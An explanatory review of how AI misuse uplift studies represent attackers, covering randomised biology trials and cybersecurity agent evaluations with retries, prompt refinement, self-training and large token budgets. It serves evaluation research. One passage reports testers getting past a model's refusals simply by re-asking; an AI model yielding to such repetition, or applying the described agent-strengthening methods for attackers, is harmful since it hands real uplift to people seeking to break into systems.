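# How AI misuse studies represent attacker effort and human curation

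## What a misuse uplift study measures and how it represents the attacker

A misuse uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system increases the ability of a person or group to cause harm. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these studies, and companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. The main concerns are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the manipulation of opinion. Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists or let volunteers commit the crime, so they substitute students or professionals for attackers and a safe task for the dangerous one, and they set rules about time, tools and help. These rules describe an imaginary attacker, even if nobody wrote that description down. Two teams that test the same model can reach different results because they imagined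 different attackers.

Uplift is the change in what a person or group can achieve because they have an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. It takes two measurements. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If people without AI never succeed, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign in itself, since the AI has then made possible something its user could not do at all. Subtracting the success rates instead of dividing them can change which increase looks larger. A rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold ratio but only four percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a ratio of 1.5 but twenty points.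 Readers need the underlying rates to interpret either measure.

A model's raw test score does not measure uplift, because it includes no comparison with what people can do without the model. If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and a person with a search engine also manages 80%, the model has not raised that person's score, though it may have saved them time. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a raw score can also understate or overstate what people get from models. Someone who spends hours questioning several models and checking one against another may get more out of them than a single query shows, while someone else may never draw out what the model knows. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, usually lacks a comparison too. Vaccaro and colleagues note that these exercises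 usually stop once the output appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have found by ordinary means.

The control group does the task without the AI, usually with ordinary internet access. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers randomly assign who gets the AI, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the AI and not, for example, to keener participants having chosen it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, on misuse and other subjects. All but one were randomised trials, and they ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the neutral "treatment effect" as its main label because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, though the measured effect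 can be zero or negative.

### One leaflet, six designs

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system helps people write leaflets that persuade residents to support a new footbridge. They show each leaflet to a hundred readers and count how many it persuades. Volunteers in the control group, who have a word processor and web access, persuade seven readers on average.

The simplest design is a single-sample test, which scores one output per prompt, or the average output, with no retrying or selection. It represents an attacker who asks once and prints the result. If the average AI leaflet wins over eight readers, the raw score is eight and the uplift over a baseline of seven is one reader.

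Next, the researcher generates ten leaflets from the same prompt and keeps the one that a person, a program or another model rates highest. This method is called best-of-n, here with n equal to ten. If the rater can tell a good leaflet from a bad one, the score should rise because the weak drafts are discarded, even though the model has not improved. For tasks with a clear pass or fail, researchers often report pass@k instead, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

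A more engaged user reads the first leaflet, notices that it isn't aimed at anyone in particular, and rewrites the prompt to mention the school run and the ford that floods every winter. Rewriting the prompt is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, training or retries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for developers to disclose how they prompted the model, whether they used a strategy such as best-of-5, and what tools the model had.

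The user might instead collect drafts from several prompts over an afternoon and keep the best one unchanged. This is curation, a person's selection among model outputs. Best-of-ten selection by a human rater is the simplest case, but a curator outside an experiment can also stop after three drafts, ask for thirty more, or reject them all.

The user can go further and edit the output, for example by cutting a weak paragraph, correcting the cost of the bridge and adding a street name. The leaflet is then partly human work, so its score no longer shows how good the model is. A talented editor might have persuaded just as many readers without the model, and testing this requires a control group of similar editors who write without it.

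In the last case, three people have until Friday. One writes prompts, another checks facts, and the third edits drafts and tests them on neighbours. They form a human-machine team, meaning one or more people who prompt, select, correct and combine model outputs to do a task. Three people would probably beat a lone volunteer even without AI, so the right comparison is three people with the same deadline and no AI.

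In simpler designs too, if the AI leaflet is the best of ten and the control leaflet is a first draft, part of the difference comes from selection, which the control group could also have done. Giving both sides the same deadline is fairer than giving them the same number of drafts, because producing drafts quickly is part of the help AI provides.

### The choices that define the attacker

Two biology studies from early 2026 stated most of their choices openly, so their imaginary attackers can be compared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people attempt tasks in a real laboratory that stand in for steps in producing a virus. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people biology problems to solve at a computer.

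| Choice | Hong and colleagues: laboratory tasks | Zhang and colleagues: problems on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience | Self-reported biology novices: 10 from non-science fields, 47 with science backgrounds and some programming |
| Training in using AI | Four hours for everyone, before assignment to groups | Some had earlier experience of prompting or testing models |
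| Time | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Number of attempts | Unlimited | Free use of the models, with a limit of one request an hour for a deep-research tool |
| Means of recognising success | The state of their own samples | Own judgement and cross-checks between models |
| Freedom to edit | Own prompts; participants carried out the work by hand | Own prompts and own final answers |
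| Number of people | One, with messaging tools blocked | One |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On, though 89.6% of participants reported little trouble getting the information |
| Control group may use | Search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, read-only forums | Ordinary web search without AI summaries |

Both columns describe a novice working alone, but one has 156 hours and models without their filters, while the other has an afternoon or two and the models in nearly the form the public gets.

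Participants' skill with AI can affect measured uplift, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like a detail of recruitment. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to these tools would show little uplift, while the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Some of the gap comes from not knowing what the tools can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of laboratory participants who may not realise that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. It also suggests training both the AI group and the control group, since a lesson for the AI group alone might teach biology as well as prompting. Studies tend to conflate two questions that another interviewee separated: how well people use AI for a task today, which is what a trial with current volunteers measures, and how well they would use the same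 model after a few more years of learning.

Researchers disagree about what the control group should be allowed to use. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow it only basic search, while others provide human experts or specialised software, so uplift is measured from different baselines. Keeping AI out of the control group is also difficult now that search engines write AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to using them occasionally. Even with perfect blocking, a comparison with an internet without AI overstates what the release of one more model would add if attackers can already download a capable model for free.

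A study run with safeguards (refusals, filters and account bans) on estimates what the deployed product gives an attacker who does not get past them, while a study run with them off estimates what the model could give an attacker who does. The attacker's motivation also matters, although studies can only imitate it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends bonuses for reaching milestones because the attackers of concern are persistent. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people on their written tasks by the hour, without bonuses, which removed a reason to cheat.

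Nearly all of this research concerns individuals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers also need to understand uplift in groups, because some threats come from groups or institutions. One person working in a single session is a poor model of an organisation that can divide the labour and recover from failure.

A study should describe its attacker specifically enough to determine whom to recruit and what to test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a thesis by a different author of the same surname, surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, a coding company, described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere and Nvidia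 described no attacker at all. The thesis proposes specifying six attributes beforehand: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Its two worked examples make a good case for doing so. A radicalised graduate researcher with a university laboratory and little money already has the knowledge but needs help with planning, so the right participants are trained biologists. A criminal group of five with money and technical fluency lacks knowledge of its target, so the right test is whether AI supplies that knowledge quickly. "Moderately capable actor" would describe both attackers without showing that they need different tests. An evaluator also needs to know how many attempts the actor could make to judge whether pass@5 or pass@100 is the realistic figure.

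### What counts as success

Researchers measure a different outcome in each of the three main domains. In persuasion, the outcome is a changed opinion, usually measured by asking people how much they agree with a statement after reading a text. The result is an average shift across many readers, and the writer cannot tell while writing whether a given draft has worked.

In cybersecurity the outcome is a compromised test system, and the attacker normally knows at once whether the attack worked. Hacking competitions work the same way. A player who breaks into a practice system finds a hidden string of text and submits it for points. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people who worked with AI for 24 hours in one such contest with autonomous AI agents run on the same challenges. Measuring uplift would also require people working without AI.

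Biology studies measure two kinds of outcome, correct answers and completed laboratory tasks, and the results can differ. On written and computer-based problems, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as the control group. In the laboratory, with models of roughly the same generation, Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks. The studies also differed in participants and hours, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to the kind of outcome. Only nine people finished the laboratory sequence, four with AI and five without, which is too few to show that AI was useless. The result is compatible with anything from a large drop in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

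Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the control group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An evaluator would therefore report no uplift from this eight-week trial when counting finished sequences, but a modest amount when counting progress.

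Evaluators disagree about which attacker a study should represent. Some want to measure what a model typically produces for an ordinary user. Others want to measure the most that an attacker with a budget for tools and repeated attempts could achieve. Advocates of human-machine testing want studies of people who curate and edit the model's output. Still others would count the time, money and persistence an attacker needs to get each result.

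## The case for measuring the typical output and the ordinary user

Average scores are easier to compare across models than best scores. If a researcher asks a model for a thousand footbridge leaflets instead of ten, the average score will be more precise, but there is no reason to expect it to be higher. The best score does tend to rise, because each extra leaflet is another chance of an unusually good one. A best-of-n result therefore depends on n and on whoever picked the winner, as well as on the model. If one company reports the best of five and another the best of fifty, readers cannot tell which model writes better leaflets. They can compare two plain averages if the prompts and scoring were the same.

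Averages are also harder to inflate. A developer who wants to impress customers, or a campaigner who wants to alarm them, can go through a hundred outputs and publish the most striking one. Averaging all hundred removes that choice, although somebody still chooses the prompts. Picking the best output exaggerates the result even when nobody intends to mislead. If every leaflet in a study would persuade eight readers in a hundred over the long run, the scores would still vary, perhaps from five to twelve, because each leaflet went to different readers. A researcher who keeps only the leaflet that scored twelve has mostly measured luck, and that leaflet would probably fall back to about eight with another hundred readers. Retesting it on new readers corrects the error, but an average of all the leaflets doesn't need that correction.

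The remaining argument is that many people who try to misuse a model will presumably use it much as everybody else does. They will ask vague questions, believe some wrong answers and give up early. A test that removes these failings represents a kind of user who may be rare. If ordinary people do no better with the model than without it, anyone who calls it dangerous should at least be able to explain who would do better, and how.

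The average and the best case in a single set of results can support different conclusions. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a now outdated model, describes a test of whether articles and chatbots that used GPT-4o changed people's opinions on selected political topics more than articles by professional writers did. The AI material was no more persuasive in aggregate, but it was more persuasive in three instances out of twelve. A propagandist who publishes whatever the model produces should expect the aggregate result, while one who can find out which three will work can do better, though some of the three may have come out ahead by chance.

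The card doesn't state whether OpenAI used the model's first drafts or selected among several, so these tests are not a clear example of single-sample testing. The comparison with professionals also sets a high bar. A weak writer would gain a lot from a model that only matches a professional, and measuring that gain would require a control group of weak writers.

OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people about hypothetical party preferences to test the voice version. AI audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and conversations with the AI shifted it 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated voice as low risk and text as marginally medium, using thresholds it had registered beforehand. Its policy was to give a model the rating of its riskiest category, so the marginal text result made GPT-4o medium risk overall. In the same card, OpenAI gave the model ten attempts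 at each hacking exercise, so the hacking scores represent an attacker who retries and aren't comparable with the persuasion averages.

### How random assignment supports a causal claim

For any one person, the effect of having AI is the difference between what that person would achieve with it and without it over the same period. Nobody can observe both. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers give up on the individual and estimate an average:

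average effect = average result if everyone had AI − average result if nobody had it

The results of the two groups serve as the two terms of this subtraction. Because people are assigned at random, the groups differ in diligence, steadiness of hand and earlier reading only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck would plausibly produce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available, but accepts weaker designs where a trial is impossible.

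A trial that randomly assigns people to have access to a chatbot or not tests the effect of making AI available. Its main analysis should therefore count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even people who barely opened the chatbot. This suits the ordinary-user view because releasing a model gives people access to it but doesn't ensure that they use it well.

Problems can still arise after participants are randomised. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, or lose motivation because they did not get one. A company may update its model partway through the study. Participants may drop out of one group faster than the other. Under the guidelines, researchers should monitor all this and choose one main outcome before they start, so that they cannot pick the most favourable of a dozen afterwards. The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new claims, a p-value below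 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect.

The guidelines advise against the word "uplift" partly because it assumes improvement, and expecting improvement can bias how researchers design, analyse and report a study. Organisations also use the word for different quantities. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help to people who intend harm, while OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The term "uplift study" also leaves open whether the researchers randomised participants. The guidelines recommend naming the design, the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison instead.

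The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides a small example of this expectation. Its planned test was one-sided, so it could show that AI helped novices but not that AI made them perform worse. That choice is defensible in a misuse study, because an AI system that hinders attackers is not a danger.

An average effect can also hide large individual ones. If AI enables two people in a hundred to succeed but misleads two others who would have succeeded alone, the average effect is zero. Comparing subgroups may reveal the difference, but the guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect varies between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the main effect. They therefore treat red-teaming as a complement to trials, since it looks for the worst case, while a trial estimates what happens across a population.

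### The Active Site trial

Before 2025, most biology studies of this kind tested planning on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites two of them. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. Neither result shows what a person could do in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial, and its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares the gap between planning and laboratory work to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving.

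Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Half came from biological fields. Most of them took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end and averaged about 115, against a norm of 100, so the participants were ordinary in their laboratory experience but not necessarily in other ways. After the training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, and everyone worked alone for the eight weeks. The AI group could use unfiltered versions of the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

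The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

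| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The AI group finished 1.4 percentage points behind on the main outcome, with a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI of −9.9 to +6.9 points.

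The cell culture results are the best evidence that AI helped people complete anything. The p-value was 0.059 when the researchers counted everyone, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group, with a p-value of 0.025. That passes the usual threshold but misses the guidelines' stricter one by a wide margin, and excluding people after assignment loses some of randomisation's protection against bias. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. An evaluator who cares about an attacker's time would give this difference some weight even if the final success rates had been equal.

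The pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold benefit needs caution. The statistical model behind it allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all on a typical task. For the core sequence, it estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The direction changed because the model used the stronger results on separate tasks to inform its estimate for the sequence, which only nine people had completed. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but it assumes that AI has a broadly similar effect from task to task, and the participants' conversations with the AI models give some reason to doubt that.

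For cell culture, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions. For DNA assembly, the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and their answers were often wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. A novice is poorly placed to notice the models' mistakes, since recognising them takes some of the knowledge the novice was asking for.

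This pattern may explain the results for intermediate steps. The AI group fell behind on only one of the 22 steps, the final step of DNA assembly. The estimated probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The results for the other 21 steps are not independent of one another, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. Still, the direction was consistent across tasks, and more people in the AI group started each task. The trial ended too soon to show whether getting past the beginning would matter a great deal to somebody planning harm or only lead to a later failure.

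Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Heavier users and people who uploaded more images were not detectably more successful in cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

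These results surprised forecasters and specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. This is a good argument for running such trials, because specialists had overestimated what novices could do even without AI, and further tests of the models alone would not have corrected that error.

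### What few completions and lone novices leave open

Critics of the ordinary-user approach can reply that a serious attack needs only one success, and that the people most likely to achieve it are not ordinary. The first objection has force partly because a trial can be too small to reliably detect an increase in rare successes. Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to about 12%, or nearly sixty more successes for every thousand people who tried under the same conditions.

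The second half, about who the attackers are, is harder to answer with this trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's suggestions, reject the bad ones and ask sharper questions. They found no sign that AI's benefit depended on participants' reasoning ability or earlier experience of biology or AI, but they could check this only for cell culture and only among novices. Finding no differences among novices is weak evidence about trained biologists, and no evidence about teams, because everyone worked alone.

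The trial gave people up to 156 hours and put no limit on failed attempts, so it tested far more persistence than asking one question and giving up. But eight weeks is short for this kind of work, and a determined person could continue for months. The rules also forbade study outside the sessions, and the last task opened only at the 23rd session.

A defender of the trial can point out that its conditions were generous in other respects. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Real novices would have to do all of that, so their completion rates would probably be lower than 5% or 7%. The effect of AI on those rates could be larger or smaller than in the trial. AI might be especially useful for planning and organising, which the trial left out, or the extra obstacles might stop novices with and without AI equally.

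Hong and colleagues describe much the same limits. They conclude that the average benefit on individual tasks was probably modest, and that their pooled estimate makes an increase above 2.6-fold unlikely. They do not claim that participants could have run a laboratory or completed a whole project. They also caution against using the result to estimate worst-case risk, or what people could do with specialised tools built on the models. They think tests of models alone may overstate how much AI helps untrained novices, and that their own trial may understate what novices could achieve with more practice in using it.

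METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar assessment by a researcher who had helped to run the trial. The researcher describes the outcome as a combined measure of what the models could do and how well participants could use them, so a disappointing result might come from either. The researcher considers trials perhaps the most valuable single kind of evidence, but not enough to judge risk on their own. The assessment also stresses that this trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice trying to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

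*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that led its researchers to question the statistical approach. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. That gap of 40 percentage points is a difference of two people. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the successes were not entirely the participants' own.

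The Los Alamos team concluded that formal significance tests make little sense for studies like this, because people vary too much and the samples will always be small. They would prefer detailed records of where participants succeed, where they fail and how they use the AI. For example, they noted that an earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted audio and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations help explain why a model fails at the bench, which a success rate would not reveal. But a company cannot use them to work out whether AI raised the success rate by a tenth or tripled it. The conversation records from the Active Site trial suggest that researchers need both detailed records and success rates, since the average alone would have hidden the contrast between cell culture and DNA assembly.

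The models tested in the trial are also no longer the newest. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited this trial of mid-2025 models as its evidence on laboratory tasks, alongside Zhang and colleagues' result for problems on screen. Active Site intends to repeat the experiment. After seeing the first results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would finish the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters had overestimated the models the first time and may have overcorrected.

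METR's researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though the researcher considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model. The proposal also leaves skilled attackers to other studies. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no established measure of success for new work. The researcher therefore wants pilot studies to begin now.

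## The case for measuring what an attacker with a budget could achieve

An attacker who fails to break into a computer system can usually try again. They can rerun the AI model, let it work for longer, rewrite its instructions, connect it to better tools or pay for a stronger model. Most of this is cheap compared with what a successful attack might earn. If a model fails a test that gives it one short attempt, the evaluator learns only that one short attempt was not enough. A company that treats the failure as evidence that the model is harmless will underestimate the risk and may release the model with weak safeguards.

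Most of the evidence for this argument comes from cybersecurity. A hacking agent is a model that repeatedly runs commands on a computer and reads the results, and it can work for hours without a person. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that hacking is unusually easy to improve by spending more on computing, because an attacker can clearly tell when an attempt has succeeded and can keep trying until one does. Attackers also have a reason to spend, since ransomware victims alone pay them an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

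### Counting several attempts

The usual measure for an attacker who retries is pass@k. An evaluator could estimate pass@4 by running four attempts and checking whether any of them worked, but the answer would depend heavily on luck. It is better to run more attempts than that and work out how often a random four of them would include a success. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is:

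pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Suppose a model makes 12 attempts and 3 succeed. There are 495 ways to choose 4 of the 12 attempts and 126 ways to choose 4 of the 9 failures, so about 25.5% of the possible sets contain no success, and pass@4 is 0.745. An attacker with four attempts would therefore succeed about three times in four, compared with one time in four for a single attempt.

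Wei and colleagues take this formula from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and they average the result over all the tasks in a test. A simpler calculation would treat the observed success rate of 25% as exact and compute 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684. With few attempts, that method gives answers that are too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the answer more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

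An average score can't replace pass@k, because different patterns of success can produce the same average. Suppose two models each score 50% on a set of hacking tasks. The first always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@10 is 50%. The second solves every task half the time. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. An attacker who must break into one particular system would be much better off with the second model, provided each attempt starts afresh and the target does not, for example, lock the account after a few failures. An attacker who doesn't mind which system they break into might prefer the first, since it gets into half of them on the first attempt.

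The opposite problem arises when evaluators report only whether a model ever succeeded. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, counts the challenges that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once: 19 of 197 in one set, 7 of 11 long scenarios in another, and all 22 medium and hard challenges in a third. A challenge solved on one attempt among many counts as much in these totals as one solved every time. An attacker would want to know how often the model succeeds, because that determines how many attempts they would have to pay for.

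### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

Retrying is the simplest thing an attacker can do with money. Wei and colleagues tested it alongside four other improvements, all of which an attacker could make without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download, inside existing software that passed commands and results between the model and a computer. The attacker had no stronger model to copy from, no human expert and no web access, and the only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded.

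| Improvement | What the attacker does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs the agent again from the start, up to ten times | Success rose on three sets of tasks, by less with each extra attempt |
| More rounds | Lets the agent issue more commands in one attempt, up to 30 | Success rose, but the agent often got stuck repeating one command |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite the task instructions after each failure | Success rose faster than with repeated sampling |
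| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks | 33 successful attempts were enough to improve results on new tasks |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the sequence of steps the agent follows | The best new workflow beat the original, but results varied a lot between versions |

The main comparison used tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues started with 100 tasks, dropped ten that could not be solved, and kept 54 for practice and 36 for the test. In a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, the unimproved agent solved the test tasks 58% of the time. The researchers then gave the attacker eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a total cost of less than $36. Within that budget, the best strategy raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

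The baseline is the success rate for one attempt, while the improved figure is for an attacker who may try several times and stop at the first success. Part of the 40% gain therefore comes from having more chances rather than from better individual attempts. This comparison is appropriate for measuring what an attacker can achieve with $36, but not for a target that allows only one attempt, where the researchers found smaller gains. Training the model or redesigning its workflow beforehand could still help in that case, but both used a lot of computing relative to the improvement.

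Prompt refinement produced the largest gains for the money spent. When an attacker only reruns the agent, it starts each attempt with no memory of the last, so an agent that misread a file on the first attempt may misread it the same way on the next nine. With prompt refinement, the model reviews its latest failed attempt and the earlier rewrites, then adds to the task description before the next attempt. This takes only one extra call to the model and lets the agent avoid repeating an approach that has already failed.

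This result limits what pass@k can show about risk. Pass@10 computed from plain reruns measures an attacker who makes ten attempts without learning from the failures. A real attacker could do better with the same ten attempts, so the figure is not an upper limit even for ten attempts. The formula also treats all attempts as interchangeable, so it no longer applies once the attacker learns. For prompt refinement, Wei and colleagues had to check directly whether any of the first k attempts had succeeded.

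Wei and colleagues found that earlier evaluations by companies and governments had not let the agent refine its instructions between attempts. OpenAI had reported results for twelve attempts with its o3 and o4-mini models, Anthropic had used thirty for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes had used ten for OpenAI's o1. Wei and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

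When the researchers made ten passes instead of five over the 33 successful attempts during self-training, the model did better on single attempts at the practice tasks but worse when it had many. Its attempts had become more alike, so if one failed, the others were more likely to fail too. Choosing between the two versions by average score would therefore have favored the one less useful to an attacker who retries.

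The model in this study dates from 2024, and the tasks were written for teenagers. Downloadable models have improved a great deal since then. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times, so retrying can overcome safeguards as well as technical difficulty.

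Prices have changed too. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $36 from the earlier experiment would now pay for thirty such attempts with DeepSeek's model but less than half an attempt with Opus 4.6. However, DeepSeek's model made much less progress through the network on average, so it isn't necessarily the better buy. If all thirty attempts stalled at the same step, the attacker would get no further than with one.

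The tools around a model can matter as much as the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on an intrusion into a defended network and deliberately gave them no supporting software. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, adding an inexpensive piece of software undid the resulting ranking. Testing models without supporting software isolates what the model contributes, but few attackers would work that way.

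### Token budgets and simulated networks

An attacker can also leave a single attempt running for longer. Evaluators usually cap each attempt with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process. Until late 2025, raising the cap made little difference because models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular in which newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

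AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it. The success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds four points, for example, the next four points take another 10 million tokens and the four after that take 20 million more. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability.

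An average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. These sums add up for an institute that repeats hundreds of tasks several times each, but they wouldn't deter a criminal with one target. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the effect of the models from that of the software around them.

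Low token budgets also distort results by cutting off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. A task that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task needed millions. Work that would take a person a week needs billions. A model that fails the long tasks on a low budget may therefore be able to solve them with more tokens.

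The choice of budget can change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task would take an expert. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A policymaker who saw only the low-budget scores would underestimate both what the models can do and how quickly they are improving.

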